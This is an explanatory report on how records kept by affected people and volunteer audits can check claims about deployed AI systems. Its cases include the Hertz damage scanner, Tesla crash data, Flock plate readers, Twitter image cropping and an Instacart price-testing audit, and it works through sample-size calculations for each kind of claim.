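# Records kept by affected people as an independent check on deployed AI systems

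## What these records are, and what makes them independent of the deployer

Organisations use AI systems to inspect rental cars, screen job applicants, set drivers' pay, recommend videos and steer vehicles. In a dispute over what such a system did, the organisation running it usually has the most complete measurements and decides who sees them. People affected by the system can also have evidence, such as screenshots, diaries, payslips, videos, or a copy of their own data demanded from the company. Researchers, journalists and courts use this material to check claims about AI systems. How much it can prove without the organisation's own figures depends a good deal on the kind of record.

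Hertz, the car-rental company, photographs cars with a scanner from the firm UVeye, whose software looks for damage. When the scanner reported damage on one renter's car, the renter walked back to the car, saw nothing wrong and filmed it. The video is a record of the car's condition that Hertz did not make. Carscoops, a motoring news site, looked at the video and could see no damage where the scanner had placed it. Staff on the spot told the renter that they had no control over the claim. The renter posted anonymously on Reddit, and a phone video can miss a shallow dent, so the video doesn't settle who was right.

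Hertz is the *deployer*, the organisation that runs an AI system and applies it to people, whether or not it built the system. The renter is an *affected person*, meaning anyone the system acts on, including workers, applicants, patients and bystanders. The scanner's photographs and damage report are *telemetry*, the measurements and logs that the deployer's own systems produce about the AI system's behaviour. The renter's video is a *record*, meaning anything an affected person keeps or obtains that documents what the system did. An *audit* is a structured test of a stated claim about how a system behaves, with evidence that others can check. One renter's video could become part of an audit if someone stated a claim in advance (say, that the scanner reports damage only where a person can find it) and collected enough videos to test it.

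The term "audit", as used here, comes from research on discrimination. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes an American experiment of the early 1970s in which pairs of testers with the same backstory asked about flats in 25 apartment houses. Landlords told 80% of the white pairs that a flat was available, and fewer than half of the minority pairs. The researchers did not need the landlords' files to find this. The paper also cites a distinction between audits of functionality, which examine how an algorithm works, and audits of impact, which examine what comes out of it. Records from affected people are mostly useful for audits of impact.

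### Why not just use the telemetry?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it. The "knowledgeable" condition is hard to apply to affected people, because a renter, for example, knows about only one car.

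One problem with telemetry is that the deployer chooses what to log, how long to keep it and how much of it to hand over. In *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) cites studies showing that the data feeds social media platforms provide for researchers omit about half of the content that Instagram shows people on its Explore page, and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Such gaps can distort results even if they aren't deliberate. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits that looked for unequal treatment of demographic groups using data of varying quality. Incomplete data raised the risk of understating a disparity, and synthetic data, which an organisation might offer in place of real people's records to protect privacy, tended to hide disparities altogether.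 They conclude that a worrying disparity should be taken seriously if it shows up even in incomplete data.

Deployers also lose records, or say they have. In 2019 a Tesla whose driver was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and gravely injured Dillon Angulo in Key Largo, Florida. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected to Tesla's servers straight after the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. In 2024 a hacker working with their lawyers found the key data in a copy of the memory of the car's computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept, and Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional,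 and Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Whether the cause was clumsiness or concealment, the people who needed the data could not get it for years.

The deployer also has an interest in the result. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her, then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The telemetry was sound, but the company's account of it was misleading. Cruise's video showed the dragging, and staff gave the regulator a copy on the same day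 as the report. An auditor should therefore keep a deployer's measurements separate from its description of them.

The incentive is plainer at Hertz, though the sums are smaller. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) describes a renter whom Hertz charged $195 for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had seen. Of that, $80 was for the repair and the rest was fees, and Hertz offered to accept $130 if the renter paid within a day. A company that earns fees on the damage its scanner reports has little reason to look for the scanner's mistakes. The renter also has an interest in the result, and an auditor has to allow for both interests.

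### Ways to audit from outside, and the case for users

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) sets out five designs for auditing an internet platform, and later work still uses them. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm. In a user survey, people answer questions about what the platform did to them or share their searches and results. In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and saves the responses. In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor creates and runs accounts that imitate users. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers pay real people to do the same job, and the paper calls a version with unpaid volunteers a collaborative audit. This report calls both a *volunteer audit*, meaning any audit in which recruited people, paid or not, use the real system and record what it shows them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists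 the same five designs for regulators and adds a sixth, testing through the platform's official software interface.

One way to check a system is to read its code, and American law once required companies to disclose something close to it. In the early decades of computerised flight booking, travel agents noticed that SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, often listed one of the airline's own flights first even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that favouring its own flights was the reason for building the system. After investigations, a 1984 regulation gave anyone the right to ask for the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would achieve as much today, because a modern algorithm's behaviour depends on the personal data it receives, and a biased system won't contain a line of code that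 makes the bias obvious.

They thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising design, largely because scraping and fake accounts risked breaking US computer-crime law, while a person using a website did not. That argument weakened in 2020, when a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. But as Urman and colleagues note, companies can still threaten researchers with lawsuits they can't afford.

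A stronger argument for involving users concerns where the information comes from. Hacohen (2023) argues in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* that a platform auditing itself has the best access to the system but the weakest motive to find fault with it. An auditor hired by the platform has good access but also a reason to please its client. Independent academics, journalists and regulators have the motive but lack the access. Legislators have tried to fix this by ordering platforms to share data with outsiders, but Hacohen objects that the platform then controls the information its critics depend on. The conflict of interest remains, and the platform may also gain a seal of approval it doesn't deserve.

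Users can provide evidence independently of the deployer because they supply the system's input and see its output. Hacohen distinguishes audits in which users assist an outside auditor with their data (user-assisted) from those that users start and run themselves (user-driven). Either kind can corroborate what a platform reports. For instance, an auditor could compare a platform's stated policy on removing posts with users' evidence of which posts it removed. Such evidence could also expose a deployer that answers auditors differently from how it answers users.

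The case is even stronger outside social media. Urman and colleagues point out that in hiring, banking, policing and immigration, outsiders mostly cannot run experiments on the algorithm. The records an applicant or suspect has kept may be the only evidence that the institution doesn't control.

Hacohen overstates the independence of user-based audits in calling them "entirely independent" of the platform, because some users' records come directly from the platform's database.

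### Four questions about independence

A record's independence from the deployer depends on who generated it, who held it, who selected it and who interprets it. Financial auditing already separates the origin of a record from its custody. The PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where a company got the outside information it passes to them, because an outside origin alone does not make information reliable. AI systems often reverse this arrangement, with the deployer making the record and the affected person holding it.

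| Record | Who generated it | Who held it | Who selected it | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The deployer's system made the content; the person's device captured it | The person | The person, who chose the moment | Open until someone explains it |
| Handwritten diary | The person | The person | The person | The person, in the act of writing |
| Dashcam video | The camera, which usually has no tie to the deployer | The person | The person, who picks the clip | Open until someone explains it |
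| Log file on the user's disk | The deployer's software | The person, though the software may be able to change it | The deployer, through what it logs | Partly the deployer, through its labels |
| Data export | The deployer | The deployer, then the person | The deployer | Partly the deployer, through its categories and totals |

Whether dashcam records are independent depends on who the deployer is. In September 2025 a police sergeant in Colorado accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package worth $25 or less. Cameras from Flock, a company that sells AI licence-plate readers, had recorded Elser's truck in the town that day. Elser assembled video and GPS records from the truck, a location history from Google and images from a tailor's security cameras, and the police voided the summons. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported the case, and in November it reported that the town would discipline the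 officer. Nearly everything in Elser's file came from some company's software, but none of it came from the police or Flock, so it was independent for this dispute. If the dispute had been about the truck's own driver-assistance system, the same video would have been the manufacturer's telemetry.

Elser's case also shows why interpretation should be treated as a separate question. Flock's cameras correctly recorded that the truck was in town, but the sergeant drew the wrong conclusion from that. The Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over these cameras, collected cases of plate-reader mistakes in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). It attributes only about a third of the mistakes to the machines, and the rest to officers who entered wrong information or misread the data. In the Tesla trial, Tesla's lawyer said the recovered snapshot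 proved that the driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Often the deployer alone interprets the records. Another Carscoops article reported that Hertz has disregarded renters' videos that seemed to show scanner errors.

Some deployers' software, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, writes a log file on the user's own disk. Such a log is only partly independent of the deployer. The user can copy it before anyone alters it, which is valuable, but the deployer decided which events to log, and its software may still be able to overwrite them. After the Key Largo crash, the car's computer marked its local copy of the snapshot for deletion. Tesla later proposed switching the computer on to see what it held, and the hacker objected that this could destroy the evidence. The plaintiffs' side held the computer, but this protected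 the data only because they worked from a copy.

A data export is the set of files a deployer hands over when someone asks for their data, such as the trip and pay files that Uber drivers have obtained. The person holds the files and can pass them to an auditor without anyone's permission, but the deployer generated every line. Stravato Emes points out that changing who asks for a platform's data doesn't change where it comes from, and that the platform still decides what to retain, how to structure it and what to release. TikTok's exports, for example, list links to the videos a person watched but don't include the videos, and once a link expires nobody can tell what it showed. An export is therefore only partly independent. If the deployer's database is wrong, the export will be wrong in the same way, so agreement between the two proves very little. An export can still reveal that a deployer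 has contradicted itself, because the person's copy stays the same when the deployer changes its public account.

### One encounter

A user's record still shows only one encounter, a limitation that Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge. Platforms personalise what they show, so one person's trial reveals little about how the system treats everybody else. A single odd recommendation could have any number of causes, and becomes a problem if it is part of a widespread pattern. With plate readers, for example, Elser's file proved one accusation false but didn't show how often such accusations are false. The Institute for Justice's list also includes Roseville, California, where Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony. The cameras had misread the plate in 71% of those alerts, a rate that no driver could have calculated from their own record.

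Detailed records of one person's side of one encounter can't show the wider pattern. Only more records, from people chosen with some care, can help with that. The usual reply to this objection is that telemetry also lacks information, about the user's side of the encounter. Stravato Emes gives the example of a log showing that a platform served someone a run of body-image videos at 11 at night. A researcher can't tell from the log whether the person was searching for the videos or sliding into something harmful, or what state they were in afterwards. This gap doesn't answer the objection, but it is a good reason to want both kinds of evidence, and Stravato Emes asks for user-side data in addition to platform data.

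The reply also relies on the kind of evidence that Sandvig and colleagues trust least. They warn that people misremember, and that some give the answer they think the researcher wants. In other survey research, they note, the pressure to please has produced error rates as high as 50% when investigators compared what people reported with what they had done. They recommend collecting screenshots, saved pages and browser data instead, but these don't record distress. Stravato Emes proposes brief, frequent self-reports that people fill in during ordinary life, a method from clinical psychology and public health. That should reduce memory errors, but it does less about people who want to please the researcher or who already know what the auditors hope to find.

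## Deciding what the records must prove, and how many are needed

How many records an auditor needs depends on what they have to prove. They might need to show that a behaviour occurs at all, that it affects some share of people, that it falls harder on one group than on another, that it changed on a certain date, or that some factor causes it. With the Hertz scanner, one bill for a dent that isn't there would prove that such bills occur. It wouldn't show whether they are common, whether they increased after a software update, or whether rain on the paintwork causes them.

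### From a suspicion to a claim

Most of these questions start when somebody notices something odd. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people came across harmful behaviour while using a system normally. They describe four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others, people form and test explanations, and sometimes the company fixes it. In 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the user. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Other users then put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, so they swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. That is decent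 evidence against the tie theory, but it comes from a couple of photographs that people picked themselves.

Two other cases show how the records needed depend on the type of claim. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Any guest could check that in minutes. On Yelp, small-business owners suspected that the site hid favourable reviews of businesses that had refused to buy advertising. This is a claim about cause, and people on Yelp's forums had a rival explanation, that the filter hid reviews from accounts with no picture and few friends. Complaints from owners who had refused, however many, couldn't show which explanation was right. Someone would also have had to count how many favourable reviews disappeared over the same months at similar businesses that did advertise.

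The Yelp case failed in court for lack of scientific evidence, according to Shen and colleagues, yet it got far more publicity than the Booking.com case, where users had proved their point. (They also write that the Yelp dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, but the article they cite is about nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which are much easier to file.)

Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so their collection mostly leaves out suspicions that led to nothing. They describe their four phases as untested assumptions, and some of their "everyday users" were also professional researchers. Users can also overlook faults. In the workshops described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), people auditing search results missed faults in a ranking model once it had performed well enough for them to trust it. Everyday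 use is therefore a good source of suspicions, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works properly.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recommends turning a suspicion into a testable scenario that names the affected party, the harm, the part of the system involved and the wider impact. For example, it replaces "harm to mental well-being" with a social media timeline that shows too much content about self-harm to a young adult in a personal crisis. In the same way, "the scanner is unfair" could become "the scanner's damage report leads Hertz to bill renters for damage that a person inspecting the car cannot find".

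### Showing that a behaviour occurs

For some behaviours, one genuine record is enough, because the system should never behave that way. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing. Their example is Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas", where nobody needed to show how often it happened.

Records are harder to interpret when none of them shows the behaviour. If it affects a share *p* of people, the chance that *n* independent records all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, the auditor needs 299 records. With 100 records, the chance is only 63%.

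| Share of people affected | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Medical researchers use the same equation in reverse. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses it to find the highest plausible rate of an adverse event when none of *n* patients has had one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the shortcut that drug-safety specialists call the "rule of three". If there are no events among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/*n*. So 300 records with no instance of a behaviour show that it probably affects no more than 1% of the people the sample represents, but they don't show that it never occurs.

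The formula assumes that the records are independent and that people recognise the behaviour. If a system treats the same person the same way every time, ten screenshots from one person count as one record. If contributors notice only half of the instances, 598 records are needed instead of 299. An auditor should count the people who looked and reported finding nothing, and leave out those who never replied. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries, which is much better evidence if 99% of residents answered the question than if 10% did.

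### Measuring how common it is

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more records than spotting it. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of records, so halving the margin takes four times as many records. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, and an auditor then needs 385 records for a margin of 5 percentage points, 1,068 for 3 points and 9,604 for 1 point.

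A large sample of the wrong people or pictures will still give the wrong rate. Twitter users had also complained that the cropping software focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested this for the company on 100 celebrity photos of each gender and found that at most 3 in 100 crops missed the head. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran Twitter's software on 336 full-length photos of women standing in front of company logos on red carpets. They judged that 138 of the crops (41%, plus or minus about 5 points) focused on the body instead of the face. The logos often drew the crop away from the face.

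Both figures can be right, because they describe different sets of photos. Neither is the rate for all photos on Twitter; estimating that would require a sample of what people post. The 5-point margin is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 336 photos were independent. Rates in individual albums ranged from 19% to 79%, so another album's rate could easily be far from 41%.

Records that people send in because something went wrong can't show how often things go wrong, since people with nothing to complain about rarely write in (a form of selection bias). Drug regulators tell companies not to use spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

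### Comparing groups

To show that a system treats one group worse, an auditor needs records from both groups, ideally of the same request made at the same moment, so that differences in timing or wording can't explain the result. The auditor also has to decide which people count as comparable, because a system can give two groups the favourable outcome equally often overall but not among people who share certain characteristics, or the reverse. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) calls the first kind of equality demographic parity and the second conditional demographic parity.

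The outcome of the Apple Card dispute depended on what the records had to prove. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson found that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator then reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). The regulator compared women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics", as *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports. The finding relied on the bank's own underwriting data and doesn't settle whether women in general got lower limits than men.

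Vinay Prabhu, a data scientist, tested Twitter's image-cropping software on 92 images that each paired standardised portraits of a Black face and a white one. Gizmodo reported that the software picked the Black face in 52 of them, the reverse of what most users suspected. With 92 trials the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result is compatible with no preference. Yee and colleagues later ran 10,000 random pairs for each comparison, with a margin of 1 point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) put the overall preference for white faces at 4 points above an even split. A tester needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a preference that size.

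More of the same portraits might not have helped Prabhu, though. The portraits had plain white backgrounds, while most of the celebrity photos had dark ones. Yee and colleagues suspect that the software favours whichever face contrasts more with its background, but they call this explanation speculative. If they are right, a test with 10,000 white-background portraits would have precisely measured a preference for Black faces that was caused by the backgrounds.

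When the two groups consist of different people, the number needed in each is roughly 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power* of the test).

| Rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
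| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 15% and 10% | 683 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 |

The housing testers of the 1970s could manage with 25 apartment houses because the gap they found was enormous. Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare fault takes thousands of people, and most volunteer groups will never be that big.

### Dating a change and finding its cause

To show that a system changed on a certain date, an auditor needs records made before that date, and usually can't create them afterward. The records also need exact dates, because systems change often. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audit findings about the app are hard to reproduce and stay valid only for a short time.

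A before-and-after difference can have other causes, such as a holiday season, so the auditor should also follow something that the change shouldn't have affected. Harpenau and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Waldfogel compared how Amazon ranked its own brands and other major brands before and after the European Union put the company under stricter competition rules. This design needs many records. If a rate rises from 10% to 15% in one set of people and stays at 10% in the comparison set, detecting the difference takes about 1,250 records in each of four sets (two before, two after), unless the same people contribute both times.

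To test a claim about cause, the auditor should change one factor, hold the rest constant and see whether the output changes. Swapping the politicians' ties was a small test of this kind. Harpenau and colleagues point out that real users' records are weak evidence of cause because people differ in many unrecorded ways. Sometimes, though, the factor changes without the auditor's intervention. In a study they review, Chen and Tsai (2024) checked whether Amazon recommended a product less when Amazon had run out of it but another seller still had it. They repeated the check for times when the other seller ran out, in case any shortage had that effect.

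Even a good experiment from outside can show which input changed the result, but not which part of the software is responsible or how to repair it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists both limits among the known weaknesses of black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Knowing the input may still be enough for someone disputing a decision.

### Writing the plan down first

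The detection formula also gives the auditor's risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated measures of a system that has no fault, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Checking the results five times along the way and stopping as soon as they look significant raises a 5% risk to about 14%. An honest auditor can make either mistake. An auditor who has heard a hundred angry stories will find it easy to believe that the one measure that raised an alarm was the right one all along.

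The remedy is to write down the claim, the measure, the comparison, the number of records and the exclusion rules before collecting anything, and to publish the document with a date. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) is a recent example from another kind of audit, which checks whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. It fixes a 5% error level and 80% power, and selects its best detection method before calculating how well the audit will work. Deployers have the same duty. Twitter tested its cropping software for bias before launch, but admitted in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that it should have published the method at the time so that outsiders could repeat the test.

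Exclusion rules need the most care because they look routine. In an audit of the Hertz scanner, someone will have to exclude videos that are too dark to judge. A person who knows which videos support the renters will tend to keep the dark ones that do, so someone who doesn't know should apply the rule. The auditor should also exclude the records that first raised the suspicion, since they were bound to fit it.

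A fixed plan can miss things nobody anticipated, and everyday users are good at spotting them. An auditor can still follow up a surprise, but should report it as a new suspicion and test it on new records.

### Matching the claim to a method

| Claim | Comparison needed | Rough number of records | Suitable collection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It occurs | None, if it should never happen | 1 genuine record; 299 for a 95% chance of catching something that affects 1% of people | Screenshots, videos, incident reports |
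| It affects a certain share | A sample that resembles the population in the claim | 385 for a margin of 5 points | Volunteer audit with a recruited sample; donated data exports |
| It falls harder on one group | Same request, same moment, people alike in the respects that matter | 683 per group to tell 15% from 10% | Volunteer audit; matched sock-puppet accounts |
| It changed on a date | Dated records from before and after, plus something the change shouldn't affect | About 1,250 in each of four sets for a rise from 10% to 15% | Logs and diaries kept throughout; data exports that reach back far enough |
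| A factor causes it | Inputs that differ only in that factor | As for groups; far fewer if the system always gives the same answer to the same input | Sock-puppet accounts; volunteers whom the auditor assigns to instructions at random |

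## Recruiting volunteers to record what a system shows them

A shopper who sees one price for a box of cereal can't tell whether somebody else is seeing another, so complaints are a poor way to find price differences. In 2022 Instacart, the American grocery-delivery company, bought Eversight, whose AI software lets shops test different prices on different customers. Instacart told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." In September 2025 Consumer Reports (a non-profit that tests products), Groundwork Collaborative (a think tank) and More Perfect Union (a non-profit news organisation) ran a volunteer audit to find out how extensive this testing was.

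### How the Instacart audit worked

A team tested whether Instacart shows different people different prices for the same item, from the same store, at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative reports that Consumer Reports emailed members who had already taken part in at least one of its research projects, and that the team also recruited volunteers through social media and among More Perfect Union's members.

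Four of the five sessions took place by video call and lasted about an hour. Each covered one store: a Safeway in Seattle, a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and a Target in North Canton, Ohio. Researchers helped the volunteers open an Instacart account if they needed one, enter the store's address and choose in-store pick-up, so that delivery couldn't affect the prices. Everyone then added the same 18 to 20 items to their cart, but nobody bought anything. At the end they took screenshots, uploaded them and filled in a survey about themselves.

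The two Target tests were an exception to the pick-up rule, because volunteers entered the store's own address for delivery. Delivery is unlikely to have caused the differences between volunteers, since they all had the same destination, but the audit didn't remove it from every one of the five sessions.

The fifth session tested another possible cause, the volunteers' own locations. A local non-profit helped gather people in a conference room about a mile from a second Safeway in Washington, and they shopped side by side on their own devices. The results looked the same as those from the video calls. The group was not a control group in the usual sense, since nobody in the room was protected from price tests. It was also small, with 14 usable submissions.

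The researchers received data from 437 people and could use 193 of the submissions (44%). Some volunteers didn't want to create an account, or had trouble with the shopping, the screenshots or the upload. Others left items out of their screenshots, or chose the wrong size (an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one), the wrong quantity, or a Target in Minneapolis instead of Saint Paul. These problems arose even though the volunteers were comfortable with video calls, many were experienced volunteers, and a researcher talked them through each step. At the same rate of loss, an auditor who needs 385 usable records would need about 870 submissions.

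Most of these exclusions made the audit more reliable, because a bigger box of cereal could have been mistaken for a higher price on the same item. But some volunteers said they couldn't find a particular item in the app. If Instacart had been showing certain products only to certain shoppers, excluding incomplete carts would have hidden that. An auditor should count such cases separately from volunteers' mistakes.

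### What the volunteers saw

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the biggest gaps were 23%. At one Washington Safeway, different shoppers saw a dozen eggs priced at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79.

The differences in whole baskets were smaller, because a shopper could get a high price on one item and a low one on another.

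| Store | Lowest total listed | Highest total listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative puts the average gap at about 7%. The totals in the table give a lower average, 6.3%, perhaps because the published account doesn't list every total. Both figures compare the highest and lowest totals, and most pairs of shoppers differed by less.

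The most convincing result is that the prices clustered. In Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and people in the same group saw identical prices on every item. Volunteer errors or an app glitch might produce a few odd totals, but wouldn't give several strangers identical prices across a whole basket.

The shares of shoppers in each group are much less certain. Groundwork Collaborative reports that 8% of the Seattle shoppers got the lowest total, but the online sessions averaged 45 usable submissions each, so that 8% is about three or four people. This is enough to show that totals differed, but it is weak evidence of how many Instacart customers got each one.

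In November another 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The researchers left this test out of their averages. The test is a good way to find more examples, but it can't rule out price testing at the other retailers, which might have been testing prices on different products.

### Random tests or personal prices?

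Instacart did not dispute that shoppers saw different prices. It said they were in short-term A/B tests, which show groups of people different versions of something and compare how they respond. Instacart said it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store location, and that some saw a price slightly above the earlier one while others saw a price slightly below it. It also said that neither it nor the retailers used personal data to set item prices.

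Instacart also objected to the term "dynamic pricing", saying that its test prices don't change from minute to minute. This helps the auditors, because a volunteer who was a minute slower than the others should still have seen the same price.

The remaining dispute is over how Instacart chose who saw which price. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, then ran regressions that included these factors together. They found only small differences, which could easily have been due to chance. But they hadn't collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests, so they could check whether regular customers paid more only among the Target volunteers.

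The audit is decent evidence against a large surcharge for, say, women or older people, but it could have missed a small one. Judging by the share of shoppers at each total, basket prices in North Canton typically varied by about 2.5% around the average. With that much variation, a test of 193 people split into two equal groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in average price. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the difference would have to be about 1.7% for the same chance of detection.

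It also couldn't test for characteristics that the survey didn't cover. If Instacart had sorted people by how often they abandon a full cart, the result would have looked random to the auditors. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) points to patents held by Instacart and Eversight that mention purchase history, income and household size. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. That's plausible, since companies patent many things they never do, and a patent is weak evidence of what happened in September 2025.

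Costco accidentally sent Consumer Reports an email about the practice. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) reports that the email was between Instacart and Costco, called the practice "smart rounding", and confirmed that Instacart was testing how sensitive customers were to price. A random A/B test would have the same purpose, so the email doesn't settle the question either.

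Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. Gardner and Gedye reply that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes only from the Seattle Safeway (in North Canton, nearly 63% got one of the two lowest totals), and it doesn't contradict Instacart's claim, because the standard price may not be the lowest. At the Seattle store, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest price, and 8% saw them at $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, most volunteers saw the standard price even though almost all paid more than the lowest one. The auditors would have needed the price from before the test to know who was paying extra.

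Instacart's denial is also limited to item prices. The company acknowledged that brands using its advertising product may draw on behavioural data for discounts and promotions. Volunteers at one Washington Safeway could all buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the volunteer. The researchers couldn't explain why some people were given the impression of a better deal.

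Repeating the sessions with the same people would have helped test Instacart's explanation. If the company was reassigning customers at random, a volunteer with an expensive basket one week should usually have had a cheaper one later. If the same people kept getting the high prices, the explanation would look much weaker. Auditors could test the role of personal data more directly by running accounts with different shopping histories.

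### The $1,200 figure

The most widely repeated figure was $1,200 a year. Instacart estimates on its website that groceries cost $363 per person per month, which comes to $17,424 a year for a household of four. Seven per cent of that is about $1,220.

Consumer Reports' *Letter to FTC re Instacart pricing* (2025) describes $1,200 as a possible "cost swing" for a household of four. Groundwork Collaborative uses the same phrase in its summary, but later writes that a household exposed to average fluctuations will spend roughly $1,200 extra. Lozo then reported that the pricing can cost shoppers an extra $1,200. These claims about extra spending differ from the original one, because a $1,200 swing is the difference between a household that gets the highest total on every order for a year and one that always gets the lowest.

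Random assignment would make either outcome extremely unlikely. Suppose a household orders once a week and each time gets one of the North Canton totals at random, in the proportions the volunteers saw. It would pay about 2%, or about $350 a year, more than a household that always got the lowest total. Over 52 orders, its yearly bill would be within about $120 of the average 19 times out of 20. The $1,200 figure would make sense only if Instacart kept people in the same price group all year. The auditors tested each store once, so they have no evidence that it did.

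The cost of the experiments to shoppers is the difference between what people paid on average and what they would have paid without any tests, and even the $350 figure doesn't measure that. Nobody outside Instacart and its retailers knows the second number. If the standard prices were near the top of the range, the tests may have saved shoppers money.

Instacart called the claim "statistically indefensible". It was right to object to extrapolating one day's results to a year, but wrong to say that the auditors had used a single basket, since they had totals from five stores. The auditors could easily have published the average gap without the annual bill. Their main finding didn't need the annual bill, and including it gave Instacart something to attack other than the price differences.

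### What happened next

The audit came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately and that retailers could no longer use Eversight to run them. Families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the company had offered the service since 2023 and declined to say how many customers it had affected. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and food brands can also still test promotions and discounts on customers. Instacart admits that behavioural data may play a part in discounts.

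Volunteers can easily check the promise in another session. If 5% of a store's shoppers were still seeing a different price, 59 usable submissions would very probably include at least one showing it.

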